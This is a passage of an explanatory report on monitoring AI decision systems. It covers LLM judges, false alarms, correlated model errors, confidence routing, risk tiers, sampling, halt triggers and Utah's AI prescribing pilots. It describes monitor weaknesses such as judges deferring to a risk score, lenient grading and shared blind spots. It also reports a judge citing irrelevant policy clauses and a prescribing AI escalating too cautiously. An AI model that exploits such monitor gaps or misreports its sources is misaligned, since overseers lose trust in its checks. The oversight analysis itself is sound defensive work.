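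In the first step, the model reads the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy one by one and turns those that set requirements for an application into rules. Voboril ran this step five times. The runs produced 37 different rules in total, and 33 of them appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. Staff can correct the list before anyone uses it.

In the second step, the model checks one application against one rule at a time. It classifies the application as complying with the rule, breaking it, falling under a listed policy exception, lacking information or needing a person's judgment, and gives evidence for its answer.

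Voboril tested the prototype on 11 real applications with 13 known policy exceptions, and it flagged 11 of the exceptions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 96%. In one miss, the model identified the exception but passed the application because the account manager had already mentioned the exception. In the other, it could not determine whether conditions listed at the end of the application applied to the new loan or an old one. The prototype also found problems that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

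Of the 396 checks, 106 had a result other than "compliant", almost ten per application. Some of these findings overlapped and some were wrong. Voboril and the bank's expert examined only a selection of them, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

The false alarm rate can be very high. Panda gave language models company accounts and a checklist of relationships to verify, and nine of 14 test runs flagged 95% to 100% of the correct accounts. The checklist was probably part of the problem, because some of its sums add up only if the accounts list every component. One run flagged none of the correct accounts and still caught 79% of the errors when the numbers were rounded as in real filings. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores a judge by its detection rate minus its false alarm rate, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

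### What the judge can read

A judge's score also depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors, such as a skipped blood test or a dose ten times too high, in correct records of AI agents working with patients' files. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The table shows the models' average results for errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, when Ghafouri told the models to examine each step.

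| What the judge could read | Detection rate minus false alarm rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 points | 39% |
| Also the data the agent retrieved | 81 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

Judges who saw only the final answer had no way to detect errors that left it unchanged, yet they flagged more than half of the correct records. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help. For errors that did change the answer, seeing the reasoning lowered the judges' score from 68 points to 59, perhaps because a plausible explanation made a wrong number look right. A bank's judge should therefore read the account history as well as the agent's report on it.

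A judge can also have the evidence and hardly use it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a research system that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. Its judge, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, reads evidence, policy clauses and a risk score from another model. Changing only the score, from 0.1 to 0.9, changed the verdict in nearly every case. When clear facts contradicted the score, the judge still followed it 96% of the time. A larger Llama model did so only 16% of the time.

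Much of the real transaction data consisted of anonymous numbers that no language model could interpret. A judge can reasonably follow the score when it can't interpret the data, but it then provides no independent check on the score.

This system had two other faults that would be easy to overlook. When the judge's input was too long for the available memory, the software cut it short without warning, and 70% of 120 cases ended without a verdict. The judge also cited policy clauses that didn't apply. An automatic check accepted these citations because it tested only whether the quoted words appeared in the policy.

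### Agreement with experts and consistency

Studies of financial and compliance tasks usually report how closely automated judges agree with experts. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) compared four judges with three finance professionals on 21 tasks. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *EADC* (2026), a judge's compliance scores for 36 answers had a correlation of 0.82 with a legal expert's scores.

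*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a worse result from a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked every written answer higher than the human examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses they found. Such leniency would be a serious fault in a monitor.

Even high agreement is weak evidence that a judge catches rare errors, because a judge that approves everything is right about nearly all decisions. That judge would have a kappa of 0, but a company still needs to know the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

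An automated judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that 2% to 9% of leading models' verdicts change when researchers repeat the question. In 10,000 decisions, that would be 200 to 900 verdicts, more than the 100 errors the monitor is meant to catch. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

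*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of cases in which an automated judge's verdict ever changes and how often it changes in those cases. If only a few cases are unstable, a company can find them by running the judge several times on each case, then send those cases to a person.

### Errors that models share

A monitor's accuracy on the few cases that the system got wrong is a better measure of how well it catches errors than its overall accuracy, which depends almost entirely on cases that the system got right.

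A hypothetical system makes 100 errors in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and two models could check it. Model A is right 99% of the time but repeats 56 of the system's errors, so it catches 44. Model B is right 95% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the system's, so it catches 95. Model B also flags 495 correct decisions as errors, compared with 44 for model A, which creates far more work. But if a missed error is expensive, model B is the better monitor despite being less accurate.

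The overlap in model A is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two answers to 400 questions. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two models were each right 99% of the time and their errors were this closely correlated, each would repeat about 56% of the other's errors.

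Adding more judges therefore helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller models with two sets of instructions each. With a correlation of 0.21, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth only 1.4. Errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of just 0.07, so mixing the two gave more independent evidence. Even so, a majority of the three leading models was right slightly more often than a majority of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), because the smaller models made so many more mistakes.

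*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted the mistakes it would have made itself. The judging models therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

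A monitor with a different design may still repeat the errors of the AI it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors; if their errors were independent, they would have repeated about 50%. The tasks included marking essays and rating chatbot replies, so some of these "errors" may come from unwritten marking conventions that the human raters shared.

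None of these experiments used routine company decisions, so the size of the overlap for such decisions is unknown. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model against correct answers. A company could test a candidate monitor on its own system's past errors and count how many the monitor catches. The result may be too favourable, because the test would include only errors that somebody noticed.

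### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, it flags 80 errors and 495 correct decisions (5% of 9,900). Only 80 of the 575 flagged decisions, or 14%, are errors.

The share of flags that are real errors depends most on the false alarm rate. If the monitor caught all 100 errors, 17% of its flags would be real. If it still caught 80 but wrongly flagged only 1% of correct decisions, the share would be 45%. The share falls as the AI makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same monitor would flag 8 errors and about 500 correct decisions, so fewer than 2% of flags would be real. The people reviewing the flags would then rarely see a real error, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to reduce.

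### Estimating the error rate from the flags

Flags can also be used to estimate the system's error rate. The share of decisions that a monitor flags is

flag rate = (error rate × detection rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate + share of correct decisions passed − 1) / (detection rate + share of correct decisions passed − 1)

In the example, the monitor flags 80% of wrong decisions, passes 95% of correct ones, and flags 5.75% of all decisions. The estimated error rate is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%, which is the true error rate.

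This works only while the monitor's accuracy stays the same. The table shows what happens if its accuracy changes while the true error rate stays at 1% and the company keeps using the old numbers.

| Change in the monitor | Flags in 10,000 decisions | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 575 | 1.0% |
| Detection rate falls from 80% to 60% | 555 | 0.7% |
| False alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% | 674 | 2.3% |
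| False alarm rate falls from 5% to 4% | 476 | −0.3% |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous because the system seems to have improved even though the monitor misses twice as many errors as before. A negative estimate at least makes it obvious that something has changed.

A monitor's accuracy can change when a supplier updates the model or customers start sending different kinds of cases. It can also depend on what the monitor reads before a case. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models checking mathematical solutions became more lenient when their input included earlier audits and repairs.

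Even without drift, a company must know the false alarm rate to within 0.15 percentage points for the formula to estimate the error rate to within 0.2 points. Measuring the false alarm rate that precisely takes about 80,000 decisions known to be correct. The company can estimate the error rate just as precisely without the formula by reviewing a random sample of 10,000 decisions, if the reviewers recognise the errors. The formula is more useful for spotting changes. If the monitor is stable, 75 extra flags a day suggest about 100 extra errors a day.

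A company can detect drift in a monitor by regularly running it on a fixed set of cases with known answers. The set needs new cases from time to time, or it will no longer resemble the company's work. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) recommends comparing AI judges' decisions with investigators' before using the judges. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) adds that experts should recheck judges periodically when the financial risks are high.

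### Sending uncertain cases to people

Instead of using a separate monitor, a company can ask the AI system how confident it is in each decision and send people the ones it is least confident about. This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' records. One audit question, for example, was whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system, accepted answers at or above it and assumed that people would review the rest. They calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as

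reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

The thresholds were chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. A system qualified only if the results supported the target reliability of 76% with 95% confidence.

On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. For a company with 10,000 cases a day and three-minute reviews, the difference in review rates would be 48 hours of work a day.

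In this test, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that hypothetical reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got 68% right, but GPT-5.4 would need them to get 81% right. Cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people, so a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on it.

Comparing models at a single reliability target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed human review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen gave much higher reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

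Asking a model to recheck its own decisions is a poor substitute for human review. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model that selected medical papers rechecked the 22% it was unsure about and changed none of its decisions. A human reviewer can help only if the case comes with enough information. In the simulated bank in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), 27% of the cases that a model referred to a reviewer lacked the information needed to act.

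A confidence threshold also misses every error that the system makes confidently. About 16% and 22% of the two systems' accepted answers were still wrong.

### Monitors for unfair treatment

Unfair treatment may be visible only across many decisions, as it was in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. Software can look for unfair patterns by comparing groups or testing individual decisions.

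The software compares groups by counting outcomes. If a lender approves 660 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, the gap of six percentage points is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the men may have had higher incomes or smaller debts. Someone should investigate the gap, but the comparison does not show which applicants, if any, the lender treated unfairly.

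Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, describe a monitor for individual decisions. It compares each real applicant with similar hypothetical ones. The company first defines how similar two applicants are and how far their scores may differ:

difference in scores ≤ f(difference between applicants)

The function f sets the largest acceptable gap in scores for a given difference between applicants. A lender with scores from 0 to 100 might allow a gap of at most three points between applicants who differ only by $500 in yearly income. When a real applicant scores 48, the monitor generates similar applicants, runs them through the scoring system and searches for the ones most likely to break the limit. If a generated applicant with $300 less income scores 61, the monitor flags the real applicant's score to a person, who decides whether the gap is justified.

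This method works without access to the inside of the scoring system and without waiting for a suitable real applicant. It would easily catch an AI that used gender directly, like the one in the Commission's experiment, if the company counted a man and a woman with otherwise identical details as the same.

What the monitor catches depends heavily on how the company defines similarity. If the company treats people from different postcodes as very different, the monitor will accept large gaps between them, even where postcode closely follows ethnic background. The monitor also tests only the scoring system, so it can't detect unfairness that was already in the applicant's data, such as a low income caused by past discrimination, or unfairness in what the loan officer does with the score.

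## How to match monitoring to risk

If a monitor flags 575 of 10,000 decisions a day, a company can have people review those and let the rest through. That may be sensible for closed fraud alerts, but not for a $2 million transfer that the bank may never recover. A company needs to choose which decisions people should approve in advance, which they can check later, and how many they need to check.

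### Sorting decisions into tiers

A *risk tier* is a class of decisions that get the same level of monitoring because they carry similar risk. A company can sort most routine decisions into tiers by asking how much it or its customers could lose from one wrong decision, whether it can undo the decision, how soon anyone would notice the mistake, and how many people the same mistake would affect. Wei You Pan's list in The Business Times is similar: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

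The speed of discovery matters because unnoticed errors pile up. If a bank's agent wrongly closes 20 alerts a day and nobody finds out for 90 days, the bank will have 1,800 alerts to reopen. A retailer that wrongly refuses a refund will probably hear from the customer within days.

The table gives one example for each tier.

| Tier | Example | Main risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bank sends $2 million to a new recipient | Large loss that is hard to recover | A person approves it in advance |
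| 2 | An insurer cancels a home policy | Serious harm, but reversible at first | The cancellation takes effect after 14 days, and the customer can object |
| 3 | A bank closes a money-laundering alert | Errors can be expensive and seldom come to light | Software monitors every closure and escalates suspect ones |
| 4 | A retailer refunds a $20 purchase | Small loss that is easy to correct | People review a random sample afterwards |

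The worst of the four answers should usually decide the tier. If a company averaged the answers instead, the $2 million transfer might land in a middle tier because it affects only one customer. Decisions of the same type can also belong in different tiers, since a wrong payout on a $200,000 claim does far more damage than one on a $200 claim.

Approval in advance works best when the top tier is small. If it contains 50 of the day's 10,000 decisions, reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each in about 17 hours. If managers put 2,000 decisions there out of caution, spending that long on each would take 667 hours, so reviewers would have to rush. Mitchell and colleagues call the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying close attention to them.

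Delaying a decision gives people time to find a mistake before it does much harm. Citigroup's mistaken share sale cost less than it might have because the system was spreading the orders over the day. But a delay helps only if someone checks the decision during that time. A homeowner who receives a mistaken cancellation letter will probably point out the error, but a money launderer will not tell a bank that it wrongly closed an alert. Delay also holds up correct decisions, so it is a poor choice for a payment that a customer needs today.

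For the lower two tiers, the break-even formula can help a company decide how much checking is worth paying for.

### Reading everything or only the flags

The table below compares ways to check the same 10,000 decisions, 100 of which are wrong. All the rates are assumptions. The monitor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions. People who read ordinary cases catch 50% of errors and wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions. Among flagged cases, people catch 85% of the errors and wrongly object to 10% of the correct decisions. Each review takes three minutes.

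| Design | Cases read | Hours | Errors left | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Read everything | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 99 |
| Read a random sample | 500 | 25 | 97 or 98 | 5 |
| Read only the flags | 575 | 29 | 32 | about 50 |

Reading only the flags leaves fewer errors than reading everything and takes about 6% of the time. At $40 an hour, each corrected error costs about $17 instead of $400. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each flag and still use less than a fifth of the hours needed to read everything.

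This result depends heavily on reviewers catching 85% of the flagged errors. If they caught only half, as they do with ordinary cases, they would correct 40 errors instead of 68, and reading everything would catch more. But they may well do better with flags, because about 14% of flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions, so a reviewer needs less evidence to justify an objection. If a reviewer who catches 50% of ordinary errors is just as good at telling wrong decisions from right ones among the flags, and adjusts fully to the higher error rate, the formula for the best threshold gives a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 13%.

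Real reviewers may fall short of this. Correct decisions that a monitor flags probably look more suspicious than ordinary ones and so are harder to tell from errors. Reviewers may also adjust too little.

Suppose a full review catches 50% of errors and reviewers recognise 85% of the errors that the monitor flags. Reading only the flagged decisions then catches more errors than a full review only if the monitor flags more than about 59% of all errors, since 0.85 × 59% is about 50%. If the monitor flags 80% of errors, reviewers must recognise more than 62.5% of those to beat a full review. A company should measure both rates before it stops reading every decision.

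### A simulation of food-aid payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares similar designs for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027. This rate is the money they overpay or underpay as a percentage of all benefits. States can reduce it by having experienced staff check cases before payment.

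Under risk-based review, a statistical model ranks households by how likely their case is to contain an error, and staff search the riskiest cases first, without knowing where in the file the error might be. Under AI-based review, a language model would compare the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and point to specific discrepancies. In the combined design, staff first check the AI's flags, starting with the riskiest households, and then search the cases without flags.

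The simulation did not use a language model. Chohlas-Wood took real errors from government audits of 2024 cases and generated flags at random, under these assumptions:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a file, and 80% of its flags are real errors.
- Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time.
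- Staff cost $40 an hour, of which the federal government repays a quarter.

The AI could not flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started at 6% or above. Combined review brought 26 of these 27 below the threshold, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. In Massachusetts, AI-based review ran out of errors it could detect before the state reached the target, though ordinary searches could still find some of the remaining errors.

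The sevenfold saving comes partly from assuming that flags are quicker to check and easier to resolve. Risk-based review cost only 2.8 times as much as combined review when Chohlas-Wood assumed that ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, and 4.2 times as much when flags took ten minutes each. Combined review remained cheaper in most places under every alternative that Chohlas-Wood tried, including one in which the risk model perfectly identified the cases that contained errors.

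However, none of these alternatives changed the share of flags that are real. When 80% of flags are real, staff check 1.25 flags for every real error. In the example of 10,000 decisions, where only 14% of flags are real, they would check about seven. A company with rare errors should therefore expect flags to save less than in the simulation, unless its monitor raises very few false alarms.

The simulation also shows a drawback of letting flags direct the search. In the combined design, staff who had checked a case's flags did not look for other errors in it, which is one reason the District of Columbia stayed above 6%. When staff also searched the unflagged parts of these cases, all 27 places fell below the threshold, but this usually cost more. A bank could have the same problem if an analyst corrects a flagged date in a loan file and closes the file without noticing that the income is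 wrong.

### Sampling what the monitor passes

A company that reviews only flagged decisions never sees the errors its monitor misses, so it should also review a random sample of unflagged ones. If 1% of unflagged decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so finding no errors in 299 sampled decisions rules out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

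That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, they find an error in 0.6% of cases instead of 1%, and the company needs 498 clean cases because 0.994⁴⁹⁸ is just under 5%. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 25 hours instead of 15.

Ruling out a 1% error rate among unflagged decisions is a weak test, because the whole system has an error rate of 1% and a monitor that flagged decisions at random would leave that rate unchanged. With the assumed 80% detection, 20 errors remain among 9,425 unflagged decisions, or about 0.2%. If the monitor caught only 59%, the rate would be about 0.4%. Distinguishing between these two rates takes a much larger sample. Reviewers who read 200 unflagged cases a day for 20 days, and catch 60% of the errors in them, would expect to find about five errors if the monitor catches 80%, and about ten if it catches 59%.

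A good system will also often fail the zero-error test. At an error rate of 0.2%, there is a 45% chance that 299 cases include at least one error. The company can allow for this by planning to read 473 cases and accepting at most one error, which also rules out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence if reviewers are perfect. It must choose the number of cases in advance, because a manager who keeps extending the sample until the result looks acceptable will sometimes pass a system that should have failed.

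### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A company can estimate the detection rate in these calculations by seeding errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Ruling out a 1% error rate would then take between about 415 and 650 clean cases, so a cautious company would read 650.

With 200 seeds and the same result, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many seeds, so a team's detection rate is easier to measure than an individual's. A reviewer who catches six of ten seeds could have a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so basing a bonus on that score would be unfair.

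The company should seed flagged and unflagged cases separately, since reviewers probably behave differently when they expect errors. It can also estimate the automated monitor's detection rate by feeding it seeds, which takes much less work than reading thousands of unflagged decisions. But seeds contain only mistakes that someone thought of, so the company also needs to review random samples, which can contain mistakes that nobody anticipated.

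Seeding takes less time when it is used for measurement than when it is used to keep reviewers alert. Reviewing 50 seeds takes 2.5 hours. If someone also needs half an hour to invent each one and make sure it can't take effect, the total is about 28 hours. Spread over a month of flags, 50 seeds would add less than 0.5% to the queue.

### Who owns the monitor and who can stop the system

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In the first, people correct or stop individual outputs as they occur. In the second, people watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues stress that a company has to assign these jobs explicitly and train people for them.

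In a large company, the business unit's reviewers can do the first job, and the risk function should own the automated monitor, including setting its threshold, choosing the seeds and reporting the results. The team that built the decision system has reasons to want fewer flags, especially if managers judge it by speed or cost. Developers need to learn about confirmed errors so they can fix them, but they shouldn't see the test cases beforehand, or they may tune the system to pass those cases. Internal audit can check whether the risk function's measurements are sound.

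Someone must also be able to halt the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A reviewer who finds a serious fault at night should be able to stop the affected decisions without permission from a manager whose targets depend on them.

The company should write down the triggers in advance. In the example, reviewers normally confirm about 68 errors a day. By chance alone, this number would rise above 92 less than once a year. The triggers might look like this.

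| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers confirm 93 or more errors in a day | Hold new decisions of the affected kind |
| Reviewers confirm fewer than 43 | Test the monitor and the reviewers with seeds |
| The monitor stops or loses a data source | Hold decisions until it works again |
| A lower-tier decision causes a severe loss | Require approval in advance for similar decisions |

The second row is easy to forget because finding fewer errors looks like good news, even when the monitor or the reviewers have started to miss more.

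A complete halt would leave people to make 10,000 decisions a day, too many for a company with staff for 575 reviews. The company therefore has to know which decisions can wait, and a narrow halt is usually better than a complete one. Some banks may not be ready for even a narrow halt. In The Business Times, Pan recalls asking an executive of a global bank whether the bank could adjust an agent's powers immediately. The executive called this a difficult question that needed more analysis.

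### Utah's rules for reducing review

A company also needs rules for when people can check less. Utah has negotiated such rules for an AI system that prescribes acne medicine. The state normally requires a licensed prescriber, but in October 2026 it began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health uses photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire to choose a treatment. The pilot covers eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

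Human review becomes lighter in three stages, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

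Nolla can move to the next stage only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time, no serious adverse events occur, and the state approves in writing. The system must also have caught every "hard stop", a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should go straight to a physician, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

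The order of the stages is sensible. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, and the exclusions reported in Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, such as pregnancy and a weakened immune system, keep many riskier cases away from the AI. The company must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which speeds up the discovery of harm in the later stages.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be up to 0.6%. The test for hard stops may be even weaker. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger one, a system that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could get a better estimate by adding test patients who don't qualify. Catching 59 out of 59 would show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than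 5% of similar cases.

Agreement with physicians has the same weakness as the override rate. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewing physician noticed half of those errors, the physician would agree with the AI 95% of the time and the AI would pass. The test would be stronger if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The final sample may also be too small. If Nolla writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, physicians will check about 100, and 100 cases without errors rule out only an error rate of 3% or more. A fixed percentage gives a small company very little evidence and a large one more than it needs, so setting a minimum number of cases is better. With monthly reviews, a fault that begins just after a review could also go unnoticed for weeks unless patients report side effects.

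An earlier Utah pilot suggests that 95% agreement is not a trivial requirement. Doctronic's software has renewed existing prescriptions there since January 2026. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone in that class, after which about 10% would go to random review. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because a long run of easy renewals for one drug is little evidence of how well the software will handle another.

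TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations too cautious. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about.

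Critics object to the direction of both pilots. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a loss if physicians read each case carefully. But if they have started to approve almost every case without reading it, fewer but careful reviews may find more errors.

Another problem is "scope creep", which Michelle Mello of Stanford raises in a commentary that TechTarget describes. After an organisation accepts an AI system, the supplier may change it substantially without the same scrutiny. A company can guard against this by returning to an earlier stage of monitoring whenever the model, the product or the type of customer changes. It should also tighten review faster than it loosens it, because one severe error may justify requiring advance approval again, while a few weeks without errors are weak evidence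 that approval is unnecessary.

Utah has also brought in people who did not build the systems. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state has set up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm. This gives Nolla a financial reason to find errors that the required reviews would miss.

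### Objections to monitoring by risk

Sampling cannot stop a single catastrophic error. A company that reviews 5% of decisions after the fact will miss a one-off disaster 95% of the time, and otherwise will find it only after the harm is done. Sampling also cannot show that such errors are rare enough, because ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million reviewed cases with no errors. Decisions that could ruin a customer or the company therefore need approval in advance, a hard limit or both. Limits should cover totals as well as single decisions, because an agent limited to $20 per refund could still issue 40,000 mistaken refunds in an hour.

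A monitor can also fail at the same time as the system it checks. Suppose both use the same language model, and an update doubles the system's error rate to 2% and halves the monitor's detection rate to 40%. The monitor still flags 80 real errors a day, and its total flags barely change, from 575 to 570. None of the triggers based on confirmed errors would go off, but the errors left after review would rise from 32 to 132.

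A random sample of unflagged decisions would reveal the problem fairly quickly. Reviewers who read 200 of these decisions a day and catch 60% of errors would find seven or eight errors in five days, instead of the usual one or two. This is a strong reason to keep sampling even when the monitor seems to work well. Using a different model for the monitor also helps, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the system's.

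People can also game the tiers. Caetano and colleagues report, based partly on talks with risk and compliance staff, that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when the assessment leaves room for discretion. A business unit that wants faster decisions may describe a serious harm as reversible. If payments above $50,000 need approval, someone may split a $90,000 payment in two. The risk function should assign the tiers itself, add up related payments and look for clusters just below each limit. It can also check a random sample of bottom-tier decisions to see whether they belonged there. These measures will not remove the incentive, especially if senior managers share it.

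Some people object to the whole approach because they think a human should make certain decisions, however accurate the machine is. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, HealthDay reports. Whyte also doubts that the tools can meet the standards required of people, a doubt about performance that evidence could resolve. But a driver who loses an account or a patient who is refused treatment may reasonably want someone to hear their side and take responsibility for the result, which a lower error rate does not provide.

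Companies can treat this as a separate requirement, as European law does for some automated decisions, for example by letting anyone affected ask for a person to decide the case again. Nolla's patients can already message a physician at no extra cost, but that is weaker than a right to a new decision. If a company made 10,000 decisions a day, 1% of the people affected asked for a new one, and each new decision took 20 minutes, the company would need about 33 hours of staff time a day, slightly more than it takes to read all the monitor's flags.
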